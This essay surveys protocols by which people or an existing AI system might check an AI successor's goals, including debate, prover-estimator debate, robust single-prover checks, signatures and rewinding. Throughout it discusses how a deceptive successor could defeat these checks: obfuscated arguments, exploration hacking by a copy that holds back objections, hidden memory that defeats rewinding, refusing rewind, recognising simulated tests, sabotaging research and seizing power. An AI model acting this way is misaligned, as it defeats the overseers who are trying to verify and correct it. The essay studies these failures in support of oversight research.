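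The protocols for delegated computation may partly apply when an AI system judges its successor. The system's neural network is precisely defined, so someone could in principle write its judgement as a circuit. The successor could then prove that the existing system would approve of a clause, without the existing system having to consider it. This would save computing time, but the approval would be no more reliable than if the existing system had considered the clause itself.

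### Two provers who compete

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed a method that needs no algebra. Two AI systems would argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who would pick a winner. Training would reward each system for winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. In a simplified version, Alice claims that there is at least one destination where every problem has a solution the traveller would accept. Alice picks a destination, Bob picks a problem, Alice picks a solution, and the traveller decides whether to accept it. With a thousand options at each turn, there are a billion combinations, but the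 traveller has to consider only one. Alice can win whatever Bob does if her claim is true. Otherwise, every destination has a problem with no acceptable solution, and Bob can win by naming it.

Longer claims alternate "there is" and "for every" many times. The players take turns, with one choosing the "there is" variables and the other choosing the "for every" variables. Every problem in PSPACE can be written this way, so a polynomial-time judge can decide any of them by watching two perfect players. Like the verifier in an interactive proof with one prover, the judge cannot decide problems outside PSPACE. Theorists write this result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

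The result holds whatever oracle is added. By the end of the debate, the players have set every variable to 0 or 1, so the judge's last question is about a real clause or a real holiday, and the oracle can answer it. No one needs the value at a point such as (3, 7, 20), whose coordinates aren't 0 or 1.

In sum-check, the verifier uses algebra to catch a dishonest prover by itself. Debate replaces the algebra with competition, so the verifier relies on the other player to expose the lie. The guarantee fails if that player misses the lie or decides not to mention it.

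The theorem also assumes that both players play perfectly. Irving and colleagues warn that the complexity classes are only analogies and that they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on debate should centre on learning, since a winning strategy is of no use if training never finds it. It cautions against the tempting conclusion that, because of the theorem, a human judge could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems.

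### An early experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were far too weak to hold such debates, so Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier, trained on randomly chosen pixels, that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two programs that saw the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

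The experiment showed that competition can direct a limited judge to useful evidence. But the debaters could not fake pixels, and Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the evidence a debater reveals cannot be a lie. The experiment also left out most of what makes arguments in words hard to judge, such as ambiguity and long chains of reasoning.

### Debaters with limited time

The 2018 theorem allows both debaters unlimited computing power, and the honest one may need it. For example, Irving and colleagues say debate can settle how many primes lie below a large number. For a number of 300 binary digits, the best method they cite would take about 2¹⁵⁰ steps, so no real debater could know the count.

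Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "doubly-efficient" debates, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time. The simplest version narrows a disagreement about a long calculation to one step.

Suppose a program goes through the numbers from 1 to 16 and counts the primes. Alice reports 7, but the right answer is 6. Bob has run the same program and kept his own record. They agree that the count starts at 0 but disagree about where it ends, so Alice's record must go wrong at some step. In each round, Alice states the count at the midpoint of the disputed stretch. There must be an error in the second half if Bob agrees with that count, and in the first half if he doesn't.

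| Round | Disputed stretch | Alice's count at the midpoint | Bob's count there | Where they look next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 16 | 4, after number 8 | 4 | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 9 to 16 | 5, after number 12 | 5 | 13 to 16 |
| 3 | 13 to 16 | 6, after number 14 | 6 | 15 to 16 |
| 4 | 15 to 16 | 7, after number 15 | 6 | 15 alone |

Alice and Bob now agree that the count of primes was 6 after number 14, but Alice says 15 raised it to 7 and Bob says it didn't. The judge only has to check whether 15 is prime, and since 15 = 3 × 5, Bob wins. If Alice's record had been right, Bob would have ended at a correct step whichever halves he picked. Narrowing a calculation of a million steps to a single step this way takes only twenty rounds.

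The method works just as well when the steps require judgement. If a program counts the unfair clauses in a contract, the debate narrows to one clause, and the judge says whether it is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that two debaters can settle any polynomial-time calculation of this kind, and that the number of questions the judge must answer does not grow with the length of the calculation. For long calculations that use a lot of memory, they add cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without knowing what the other copies were asked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the result as extending reliable oversight to calculations that the verifier could not feasibly perform itself. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead counts the bits of the debate that the judge must read, and also concludes that even complex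 tasks may need very little human judgement.

People can give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the judge's answers as random. In their example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater, Alice, leaves out a study as clearly flawed and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the other debater, Bob, disputes her estimate, raters look at only that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

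Small errors in thousands of such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem rules this out by assuming that if every probability shifts by at most a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of questions to the judge then grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, raters would have to give millions of answers to settle a single dispute, even if K were 1. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues have also written a formal proof in Lean with different constants.

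The bigger restriction is that Alice must be able to write out the whole calculation in steps that a person could judge. Both debaters must also predict the judge's answers accurately. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation that is short when an AI system can judge the steps may be impossibly long when a person has to understand each one. The debaters would then have to argue about a calculation that nobody has written out, splitting claims into smaller ones as they went.

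### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

When people tried debates of this kind on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano describe this in *Debate update* and call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

Factoring gives an example. Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two different secret primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without revealing either factor. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She supports this with two smaller claims, that the lower half of the range up to the number's square root contains no factor and that the upper half contains none. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing roughly where the factor lies. After twenty rounds of splitting there are about a million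 ranges, and only one contains a factor. If Bob picks a range at random, Alice will almost certainly be right about it. In the dispute over the count of primes up to 16, Bob always knew where to look because he had his own record.

A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, and Barnes and Christiano do not think it would cause much trouble in practice. But they also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. She then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. With a slight variation, she can split each assertion again so that exactly one of the four parts is false, and so on. After ten levels there are 1,024 assertions, and nobody knows which one is false.

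As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such dishonest arguments for every physics question they were studying. They looked for a reliable way to identify these arguments but found none. Length does not distinguish them, because honest arguments can be long too. Two honest arguments they mapped out had around 30 claims each when less than half complete. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favor the honest side.

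This removes much of the apparent benefit of the PSPACE theorem. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the verifier may make random checks. That means the argument has to be short enough for a debater to write out in full. An expert may know a lot that does not fit into such an argument, because it comes from seeing many examples rather than from a chain of steps. The same is probably true of AI systems that learn from data.

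### Probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice's claim is true only if ten smaller claims are all true. Exactly one of them is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which, so Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 if that smaller claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. She wins nine times out of ten and loses once, so her average gain is zero, and she no longer benefits from obscuring the flaw in her argument. But if all ten claims are true and Alice knows it,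 the same bet gains her 0.1 every time, so she does better by arguing honestly.

In the full protocol, Alice splits the claim she has picked into still smaller claims, and Bob gives a probability for each. The protocol then scores his earlier probability for the picked claim against the one that the new probabilities imply. The human judge decides whether a claim is true only in the last round. The stakes grow each round so that an honest Alice who lost money while Bob was consistently wrong can win it back when he finally contradicts himself or the judge.

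Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every possible Alice there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. That Bob keeps her winnings low if she often gives wrong answers, even when her arguments contain flaws that nobody can find.

#### Why the argument must be stable

An honest Alice may also win very little. In the example with ten claims, Bob could be completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on each smaller one. If each of those depends on ten more, and so on, he could be off by 1 point at the next level and 0.1 at the one after. Alice's winnings may become too small to affect training.

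The protocol therefore needs a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of being wrong about each smaller claim is at most ε, the chance of being wrong about the main claim is at most ρε. If the main claim depends on ten smaller claims all being true, ρ is 10.

ρ can be much lower when the conclusion rests on accumulated evidence. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least 100 of the favorable studies would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. For Bob to be certain to get the claim wrong, he would need at least a one in four chance of being wrong about each favorable study, so ρ is 4. If the claim depended on all 600 results being right, ρ would be 600.

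An honest Alice can expect to win at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of splitting. With five levels, this is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 10. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it still does not reward false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for arguments that depend on every detail, such as mathematical proofs, and using debate for less exact evidence.

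#### What the proof leaves open

The main theorem in the original preprint contained an error that came from its definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The corrected proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but does not provide a way to build him. It constructs him with a procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could run, because each step requires knowing the truth about the claims in dispute. One has to hope that training finds something like him.

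The bound on Bob's size is also a concern because it contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. Each additional claim multiplies that factor by eight, so with ten claims it is about a billion. Yet the protocol has an advantage over simpler methods only when q is much larger than ρ, which means that an argument has to draw on many pieces of evidence at once. The bound may be far from the best possible, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems from the AI Security Institute, includes the question of whether it can be improved.

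According to the same list, most real calculations have at least one unstable step. For example, a debater who misunderstands the question at the start can ruin everything that follows, however much evidence comes later. The theorem assumes that everyone already knows such steps, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Later theorems show that it also depends heavily on the rules of the debate.

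If Alice must write out the whole calculation, Bob can refute any lie by running the calculation once and comparing records, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. If she may instead split claims as she goes, a lie can be much harder to refute than to tell. She can easily assert that a range contains no factor, but Bob may have to factor a 600-digit number to show that she is wrong. Prover-estimator debate helps Bob by asking him only for sensible probabilities, but its theorem assumes that he has more computing power than Alice.

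Dishonest debaters have further advantages when they argue in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano found that such debaters avoided precise answers and made ambiguous statements, whose meaning they settled later, once they knew which meaning would help. To deal with ambiguity, Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, which lets an AI debater question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since, so it cannot choose the most convenient meaning. Other rules dealt with evasion, but none of them solved the problem of obfuscated arguments.

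The theorems also leave out mistakes by the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as correct by definition, so a false statement that the judge believes counts as true, and Bob has nothing to refute. Random mistakes matter less, because they tend to average out over many debates. But UK AISI warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. A capable debater could learn to steer every debate towards questions that judges get wrong, and an honest opponent would lose even if it understood what was happening. Trials with real models would be needed to find out whether debaters do this.

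### Who could argue against a successor?

An existing AI system could judge a debate about whether its successor has the right goals. One debater would argue that it does. The other would have to be capable of finding the weaknesses in that argument and willing to point them out.

The obvious opponent for the successor in a debate is a copy of itself, because the two are equally able. Irving and colleagues point to a precedent in Go. Someone much weaker than the Go program AlphaZero cannot judge one of its moves, but a second copy can play the best reply, and a beginner can see who has won at the end of the game. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) also train one system to play both sides in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

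A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. Buhl and colleagues outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. It makes four claims: training has taught the agent to debate well, debating well means giving correct answers in nearly all cases, continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument on this basis.

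The first claim is most doubtful when the two debaters are copies. AlphaZero's copies had no reason to lose on purpose, but a copy of a successor with the wrong goals might want the successor to be approved, and could hold back its best objections. Training can reinforce only the arguments a debater tries, so the copy would never learn to make these objections. Buhl and colleagues call this behaviour exploration hacking. They have several ideas for detecting it, such as training Bob further against a fixed Alice to see whether her winnings fall, but say they do not know how to rule it out. Exploration hacking would make the debate fail in the case that matters most, because only a successor with the wrong goals has a motive to protect itself by holding back objections.

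The existing system could argue against the successor itself, with people or another trusted system as judge. It would have no such motive, assuming that people are right to trust it. In a doubly-efficient debate, it could win against a much stronger opponent if it had time to go through the full record and could judge each step. But extra time would not make up for missing knowledge. As in Leike's backdoor example, the existing system might examine the relevant step and find nothing wrong. In a prover-estimator debate, it would need more computing power than the successor, and the estimator in the proof also consults the prover repeatedly to work out its probabilities.

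A third possible opponent is a system of similar ability that another team trained separately. It would not need good goals, as long as it tried to win the debate. But two untrustworthy systems might both gain from a decision to give AI more power, so the judge would have to rule out a deal between them.

Even an ideal opponent could struggle with the claim that the successor never pursues the wrong goal. Suppose Alice argues for it by splitting it into kinds of situation. Every part has to be true, so ρ equals the number of parts and the argument is unstable. Bob may know that something is wrong without being able to say where. Alice could instead offer many kinds of evidence, such as test results and records of training, so that the conclusion did not depend on any one of them. That argument might be stable, but only if the pieces of evidence do not all fail together. UK AISI points out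 that it is hard to tell whether evidence is independent when an AI system supplies it.

A single error could also do more harm when approving a successor than in the setting Buhl and colleagues consider. Their agent works in an offline data centre, which staff reset after each run of perhaps twelve hours, and continued training can correct its mistakes before they accumulate. A low error rate is enough there because no small number of errors can do great harm. Approving a successor that will take over the work is a single decision, and one wrong approval could put the successor in charge of the training that was meant to correct such mistakes.

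## Checking a single untrusted system without a debating opponent

If people or an existing AI system could check a successor by questioning it alone, they would not need to find an opponent able and willing to expose its lies. Debate needs two AI models of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful, so Chen and colleagues set out to design protocols for questioning a single model. In their setting, a single prover claims that a long calculation gives a certain result. The calculation depends on a judge's answers to many questions, and the verifier can ask the judge only a few of them.

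### One wrong answer in a million

No protocol with a single prover can do this efficiently for every calculation. Suppose a contract has a million clauses, the prover claims that the judge would find them all fair, and the verifier has time to ask the judge about only a thousand. If the claim is true, the honest prover convinces the verifier. Since the verifier asks about only a thousand clauses, there must be at least one that it has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of asking about.

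Now suppose clause 417,203 is unfair and the rest of the contract is the same. A dishonest prover can send the same messages that the honest prover would have sent about the fair contract. The verifier will notice nothing unless it happens to ask the judge about clause 417,203, so it accepts the false claim almost as often as it accepted the true one. Questioning the prover for longer does not help, because the dishonest prover can continue the imitation. In a debate, Bob would name the clause and the judge would look at it.

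In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved a version of this result in which the judge's answers are random, so the difficulty does not depend on a specially chosen judge. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, note that the result holds even if the verifier can exchange messages with the prover and needs protection only from provers with limited computing time. Imitating an honest prover takes little extra work, so limiting the prover's time does not help the verifier.

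### Calculations that survive wrong answers

The imitation works because one answer decides the result. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict their protocols to ε-robust calculations, whose output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. They consider this a natural condition for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little.

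Suppose a calculation depends on an expert's judgment of whether each of 600,000 medical records shows that a drug worked, and the expert would say yes for 480,000. To make the drug appear to have usually failed, a prover has to falsify at least 180,000 answers, or 30%. If the verifier picks 80 records at random and asks the expert about them, the chance of missing every false answer is 0.7⁸⁰, which is below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The verifier would need the same 80 checks for 600 million records, because the number of checks depends on the share of answers that must be false. If that share is 1%, the verifier needs about 2,760 checks for the same certainty, and if it is 0.01%, about 277,000.

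The verifier must also check that the claimed answers lead to the claimed result, without reading all of them. Once the prover has supplied a list of answers, the rest of the calculation is an ordinary circuit that takes the list as part of its input and doesn't involve the judge. The verifier can therefore check it with sum-check and related methods. This avoids the problem sum-check had with a human judge, because the polynomial encodes the prover's list and the judge has to answer only real questions.

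If no question depends on an earlier answer, the verifier can confirm which question belongs at each place it checks. This is harder when questions depend on earlier answers, because a dishonest prover could adjust the earlier part of its list to suit the later part. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover begin with a checksum for each level of questions, which is a shorter string calculated from the answers. The checksums are long enough that two different lists close to the correct one never share a checksum. The number of questions to the judge then grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels.

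These two protocols are sound no matter how powerful the prover is, but they save the judge more time than they save the verifier. With robustness fixed at 30%, the verifier's running time still grows with the number of questions in the whole calculation. A third protocol avoids this by having the prover hash its list, as in Kilian's construction, so this protocol is sound only against provers that cannot find hash collisions.

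#### How demanding the condition is

Robustness is hard to achieve when questions build on one another. Suppose the first question is which country's law governs a contract, and the next 10,000 are about how that law applies. A prover that lies about the country can answer all the other questions truthfully about the wrong country's law. Only one of the 10,001 answers is false, but the conclusion may be completely different.

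Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This can work if there are few decisive questions and everyone knows which they are. If the calculation included 10,000 versions of the question about the country, those versions would make up half of all the questions, and the prover would have to falsify about a quarter of the total to change the majority answer.

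Having several people judge each clause does not solve the problem of the contract with a million clauses. With five judges per clause, the prover can hide one unfair clause by falsifying three of the five million answers, a smaller share than one in a million. As the number of judges per clause grows, the share falls towards one in two million. Repetition protects against honest mistakes because they are scattered at random, but a dishonest prover can put all its false answers on one clause.

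As in debate, an honest prover would have to predict most of a human judge's answers. If its predictions were 99% accurate, it would pass all 80 checks only about 45% of the time. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to be equally sure of catching a dishonest prover.

### Judges whose answers fit a polynomial

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for calculations that are not robust. The verifier needs to ask the judge only one question, but the judge's answers must come from a low-degree polynomial whose value the verifier can request at any point.

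The judge in the previous section considered the clauses 01 and 10 fair and the clauses 00 and 11 unfair, which gave the polynomial x + y − 2xy. Suppose a calculation uses the judge's answers on 01 and 11. The prover encodes the two questions as the point (t, 1), which is 01 at t = 0 and 11 at t = 1. It encodes the answers as 1 − t, which is 1 at t = 0 and 0 at t = 1. After the prover commits to both formulas, the verifier picks a random number, say t = 3, which makes the question (3, 1) and the claimed answer −2. The verifier asks the judge for the value there, gets 3 + 1 − 6 = −2, and accepts.

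A prover that falsely claimed both clauses were fair would have to encode its answers as a different polynomial, such as the constant 1, which agrees with the judge's polynomial only at t = 0. With a million questions, the polynomials have a higher degree, but in a large enough field a single false answer still produces a mismatch at almost every point.

This protocol is sound only against provers that cannot solve a certain lattice problem. It also requires a judge that can answer at points such as (3, 1), which a person cannot do. Chen and colleagues have in mind a database, such as a copy of the web, whose entries can in principle be extended to a polynomial. Someone would have to calculate the polynomial's values from the whole database, and the verifier would have to trust the result. They describe the protocol as a first step towards handling judges that a simple machine-learning model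 could learn to imitate.

### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues avoid both restrictions by having the judge attach a digital signature to every answer, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The prover collects signed answers to all the questions in the calculation, then proves in a short exchange that the signatures are valid and that the answers lead to the claimed result. It can't hide the unfair clause, because it has no signature on the false answer "fair". The protocol works for every calculation and assumes only that collision-resistant hash functions exist.

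Signatures save the verifier time, but the judge still has to consider and sign all million answers, because the prover cannot forge a signature even on an answer it can predict. That may be too much work for a person, but an existing AI system might manage it, and people could then check the successor's conclusion quickly. They would have to trust the existing system to sign only genuine answers and to keep its key secret from the successor.

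### Rewinding the prover

Some of these protocols use hashes or checksums to stop the prover from changing its list after it receives the verifier's questions. Guan and colleagues instead propose rewindable interactive proofs, which rely on saving the prover's state and restoring it later. This method suits AI systems particularly well because a company that runs a model on its own machines can do both.

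The prover first works out its whole proof, including the list of the judge's answers, but does not send it. The verifier saves the prover's state at this point and asks what is written at one place in the proof. It then restores the saved state and asks about another place. The prover cannot remember the first question, so its second answer cannot depend on that question. From the saved state, the prover would give only one answer for each place, so its answers together amount to a fixed document. The verifier can therefore spot-check the proof as if it had the whole text.

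The two provers in separate rooms served the same purpose, but less efficiently. The test that caught a cheating pair one time in six would catch a single rewound prover half the time, so ten repetitions would be about as reliable as forty with the pair.

Guan and colleagues prove that, for robust calculations, the verifier needs to ask the judge a number of questions proportional to 1/ε. After reading the circuit once in advance, the verifier runs in time nearly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, however long the calculation is. The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the calculation. The guarantee needs no cryptography and holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

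It does not hold if the prover has any memory the verifier fails to restore. If the prover could save the first question to an outside file, it could read that file after being rewound and tailor its next answer to the first question. The saved state also has to include the random numbers the prover will use, because otherwise the prover could answer from a different document each time.

### A test with handwritten digits

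Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a task based on the 2018 debate experiment with MNIST. Their judge was a classifier that took six pixels of an image and output whether it would choose a given digit. The calculation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and output whether more than half of the results favored the digit. They used 50 images and increased the number of classifier queries from 256 to about 67 million.

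| Questions in the calculation | Questions the verifier asked | Verifier's time, compared with doing the calculation | Prover's time, compared with doing the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (2⁸) | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 (2¹⁶) | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million (2²²) | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 67 million (2²⁶) | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The verifier asked a median of between 74 and 80 questions at every size, because altering a typical result would have required changing about 30% of the answers. With the largest calculations, the verifier took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with about 16 for direct calculation. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct calculation.

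These times understate what the verifier could save with a slow judge. The researchers had stored all the classifier's answers in advance, so the direct calculation only had to look up each answer in a table, which takes a fraction of a billionth of a second. If each answer required a person or a large model, answering the 80 questions would take far longer than the verifier's arithmetic.

In a second test, applying rewinding to the proof system Flock nearly halved the prover's time. This was partly because the prover no longer had to hash its proof and partly because a lower security setting is enough with a live verifier.

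The digit experiment is weak evidence about harder tasks. The researchers chose images for which the calculation was robust, and every prover in the reported runs was honest, so only the proof supports the claim that the protocol catches cheats. They did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, although restoring a large AI model before every question would mean copying its state each time. They also acknowledge that the verifier did not need a prover for this task. It could have estimated the majority by asking the classifier about a similar number of random sets of pixels. The protocol becomes useful when a calculation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the experiment tested neither kind.

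### Could anyone rewind a successor?

Before a handover, the people or existing system controlling the successor's computer could save the successor's neural network and working memory and restore them between questions. They would also have to restore or cut off everything else the successor could change, including files, logs, network services and other running copies. An AI agent that normally uses these would have to answer without them, or inside a virtual machine that the verifier could restore as a whole.

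The theorem holds however intelligent the prover is, but it assumes that the prover has no hidden memory. A successor that understood the computer better than the verifier did might break this assumption by storing information somewhere the verifier had not thought to erase. The verifier would also have to finish its questions before handing over control, because a successor that controlled its own machines could refuse to be rewound to an earlier state.

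Another limitation is that rewinding only forces the successor to answer from one fixed document, which can be false. The verifier catches lies by comparing some of the answers with the judge's, and this works reliably only if a false conclusion requires many false answers.

### Are judgements about goals robust?

Suppose the calculation queries the judge on whether the successor's action serves the intended goals in each of a million situations, and approves the successor only if every answer is yes. A successor that would act badly in 30% of the situations has to falsify 30% of the answers to gain approval, and 80 checks will almost certainly expose it. But if it would act badly in only one situation, it has to falsify only one answer, and 80 checks have less than a one in ten thousand chance of finding that answer.

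The theorem does not cover the second case. Guan and colleagues guarantee soundness only for inputs on which the calculation is robust, and the verifier cannot tell in advance whether it has such an input. Chen and colleagues point out that every calculation with a million questions is ε-robust for an ε below one in a million, since no answer is then allowed to change. But with so small an ε, the number of checks would exceed the number of questions. Sampling can expose a successor that often acts badly, as can ordinary testing, but ruling out rare failures takes far more tests.

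A weaker claim might be robust, such as that the successor acts well in at least 90% of the situations. If the true figure were 60%, the successor would have to falsify 30% of the answers to make the claim appear true. But the existing system could check this claim by sampling situations itself, as in the digit experiment. A successor that acts well in 90% of the situations might also still do something disastrous in the rest.

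Chen and colleagues' argument for robustness is also less convincing here. They are right that a few errors by the judge should not change an important conclusion, but one disastrous action by the successor should. The calculation treats a mistaken "no" from the judge the same as a correct one, so making it ignore a few errors also makes it ignore a few correct reports of disastrous actions.

The calculation could instead weigh different kinds of evidence about the successor, such as training records, test results and measurements of its internal workings. Suppose it uses the judge's answers to 1,000 questions about this evidence and approves the successor if at least 600 are favorable. If the judge would give only 300 favorable answers, the successor has to falsify 300 of the others, and a verifier that can rewind the successor needs about 80 checks to be almost certain of catching it. The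 existing system could then rely on the successor's summary of evidence that the existing system had no time to read. But it would still need a reason to believe that a successor with 600 favorable answers has the right goals, and neither robustness nor rewinding provides one.

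## What certifying a successor's goals would require

The protocols so far give the verifier something definite to check, such as a total, one step of a calculation or a judge's answer about one clause. In the comments on John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth and Paul Christiano disagree about how much of the advantage of checking remains when the verifier must check a whole AI system.

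### A program that halts

Wentworth's example is a computer program that halts, meaning it eventually stops instead of running forever. Such a program is trivial to write, since it can just print a word and end. But Turing showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Wentworth concludes that people who cite P and NP draw too broad a lesson. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ supports the slogan only "among problems for which verification is easy".

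Several readers objected that the example compares different tasks, since the writer can pick the simplest program while the checker must handle any program. The writer also offered no evidence that the program halts, whereas a verifier in complexity theory is given evidence to check, called a certificate. Vanessa Kosoy formalized this objection by pointing out that for any fixed yes-or-no problem, checking never has to be harder than solving, because the verifier can ignore the certificate and run the solver's algorithm itself.

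Anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes. Someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, which is far beyond present methods. The maker can prove it by revealing the primes, which can be quickly tested for primality. Checking is harder than making here only because the checker lacks the maker's certificate, the two primes. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* allows for similar exceptions. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether given data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

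So it matters whether anyone has a certificate for a successor. An AI company makes a successor by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well in training, and this process does not produce a certificate like the two primes.

### Sending back what is unclear

Christiano replied that a verifier does not have to decide every case. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that exceeds six inches by a ten-millionth of an inch, he can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, he can say "try again". This verifier gives up some completeness to keep soundness.

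A verifier that sends back unclear programs is sound only if it never mistakes a bad program for a plainly good one. Wentworth argued that an adversary would look for those mistakes. A program written to deceive would look clear, so the verifier would not send it back. He thinks reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss problems. If they faced a death sentence for missing one, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if writers faced a death sentence for including an error, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He added that people can delegate work to AI as long as they have a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud.

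Reviewers who miss most sabotage can still be useful when a system's work comes in many pieces. If they catch one attempt in ten, and each attempt is independent of the others, they have an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty attempts, and can then stop using the system. But a handover is a single decision, and a 10% chance of spotting a bad successor beforehand is little protection. A successor with the wrong goals could also do flawless work until the handover.

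### Confirming a flaw and ruling out flaws

Wentworth says that it is easier to write secure software than to verify that software is secure. Christiano agrees for arbitrary software, and thinks this is because an attacker can concentrate on one weak spot while the defender has to cover all of them. He proposes having AI systems search for weak spots and people check what they report, because a vulnerability is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. He asked for a counterexample, a flaw that remains hard to recognise even after someone explains it.

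Wentworth replied that he would not expect to notice such flaws even if they were common, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that they are rare. As indirect evidence that they exist, he mentioned juries, which he considers unreliable even after one lawyer has explained the flaws in the other's case. Another commenter doubted this example because jurors may have had poor instructions or ignored them.

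Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so one can look for flaws that take an hour to recognise, or ten, or a hundred. In software, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can also settle the dispute by attacking the system. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

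This answer is good for software but weaker for goals. To demonstrate that a successor would seize power given the chance, someone would have to give it that chance. Testers could simulate the situation, but the successor might recognise the simulation and behave well. Someone also has to find a flaw before anyone can confirm it, and neither side could find the flaws in the dishonest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied.

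After Christiano had left the discussion, another commenter raised a more basic objection. Suppose an AI system reports a flaw, people fix it, and the system reports the next one. However often they repeat this, they never have reason to trust that no flaws remain. Christiano's argument addresses claims that a flaw exists, but certifying a successor's goals requires the claim that none does.

### The form of a claim about goals

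A single situation in which the system acts against the intended goals proves that it has a flaw, provided the judge can recognise the action as bad. The claim that it has no flaws resembles a coNP claim because it covers every possible situation. Prompts of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, already give 10⁴⁰⁰ situations.

The claim that a plan works can be easier to check, because some plans have a result that anyone can verify, such as a round trip shorter than a given length. But as a commenter on Wentworth's post points out, claims about plans can also take the harder form. Even if a plan contains no hidden message, reading the plan does not make that easy to confirm.

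The same commenter suggests that judging whether actions are the first half of a strategy to take over the world may be more like a PSPACE problem, because such a strategy, like a forced win in a game, has to work whatever the other side does. A judge might therefore examine the bad action and not recognise it as bad. That weakens Christiano's point that flaws are easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out.

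Claims about every case can still have short proofs. A program with no loops and no way of calling itself always halts, and a checker can confirm in one pass that it has neither. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but not a proof about one of them. Engineers often use this fact and accept only things that are easy to check. Many websites, for example, have users write in a simpler format than HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. This turns Christiano's "send it back" into a rule. To apply it to successors, developers would need a type of AI system that is capable enough to be worth building and whose goals are plain from its construction, and nobody knows how to build one.

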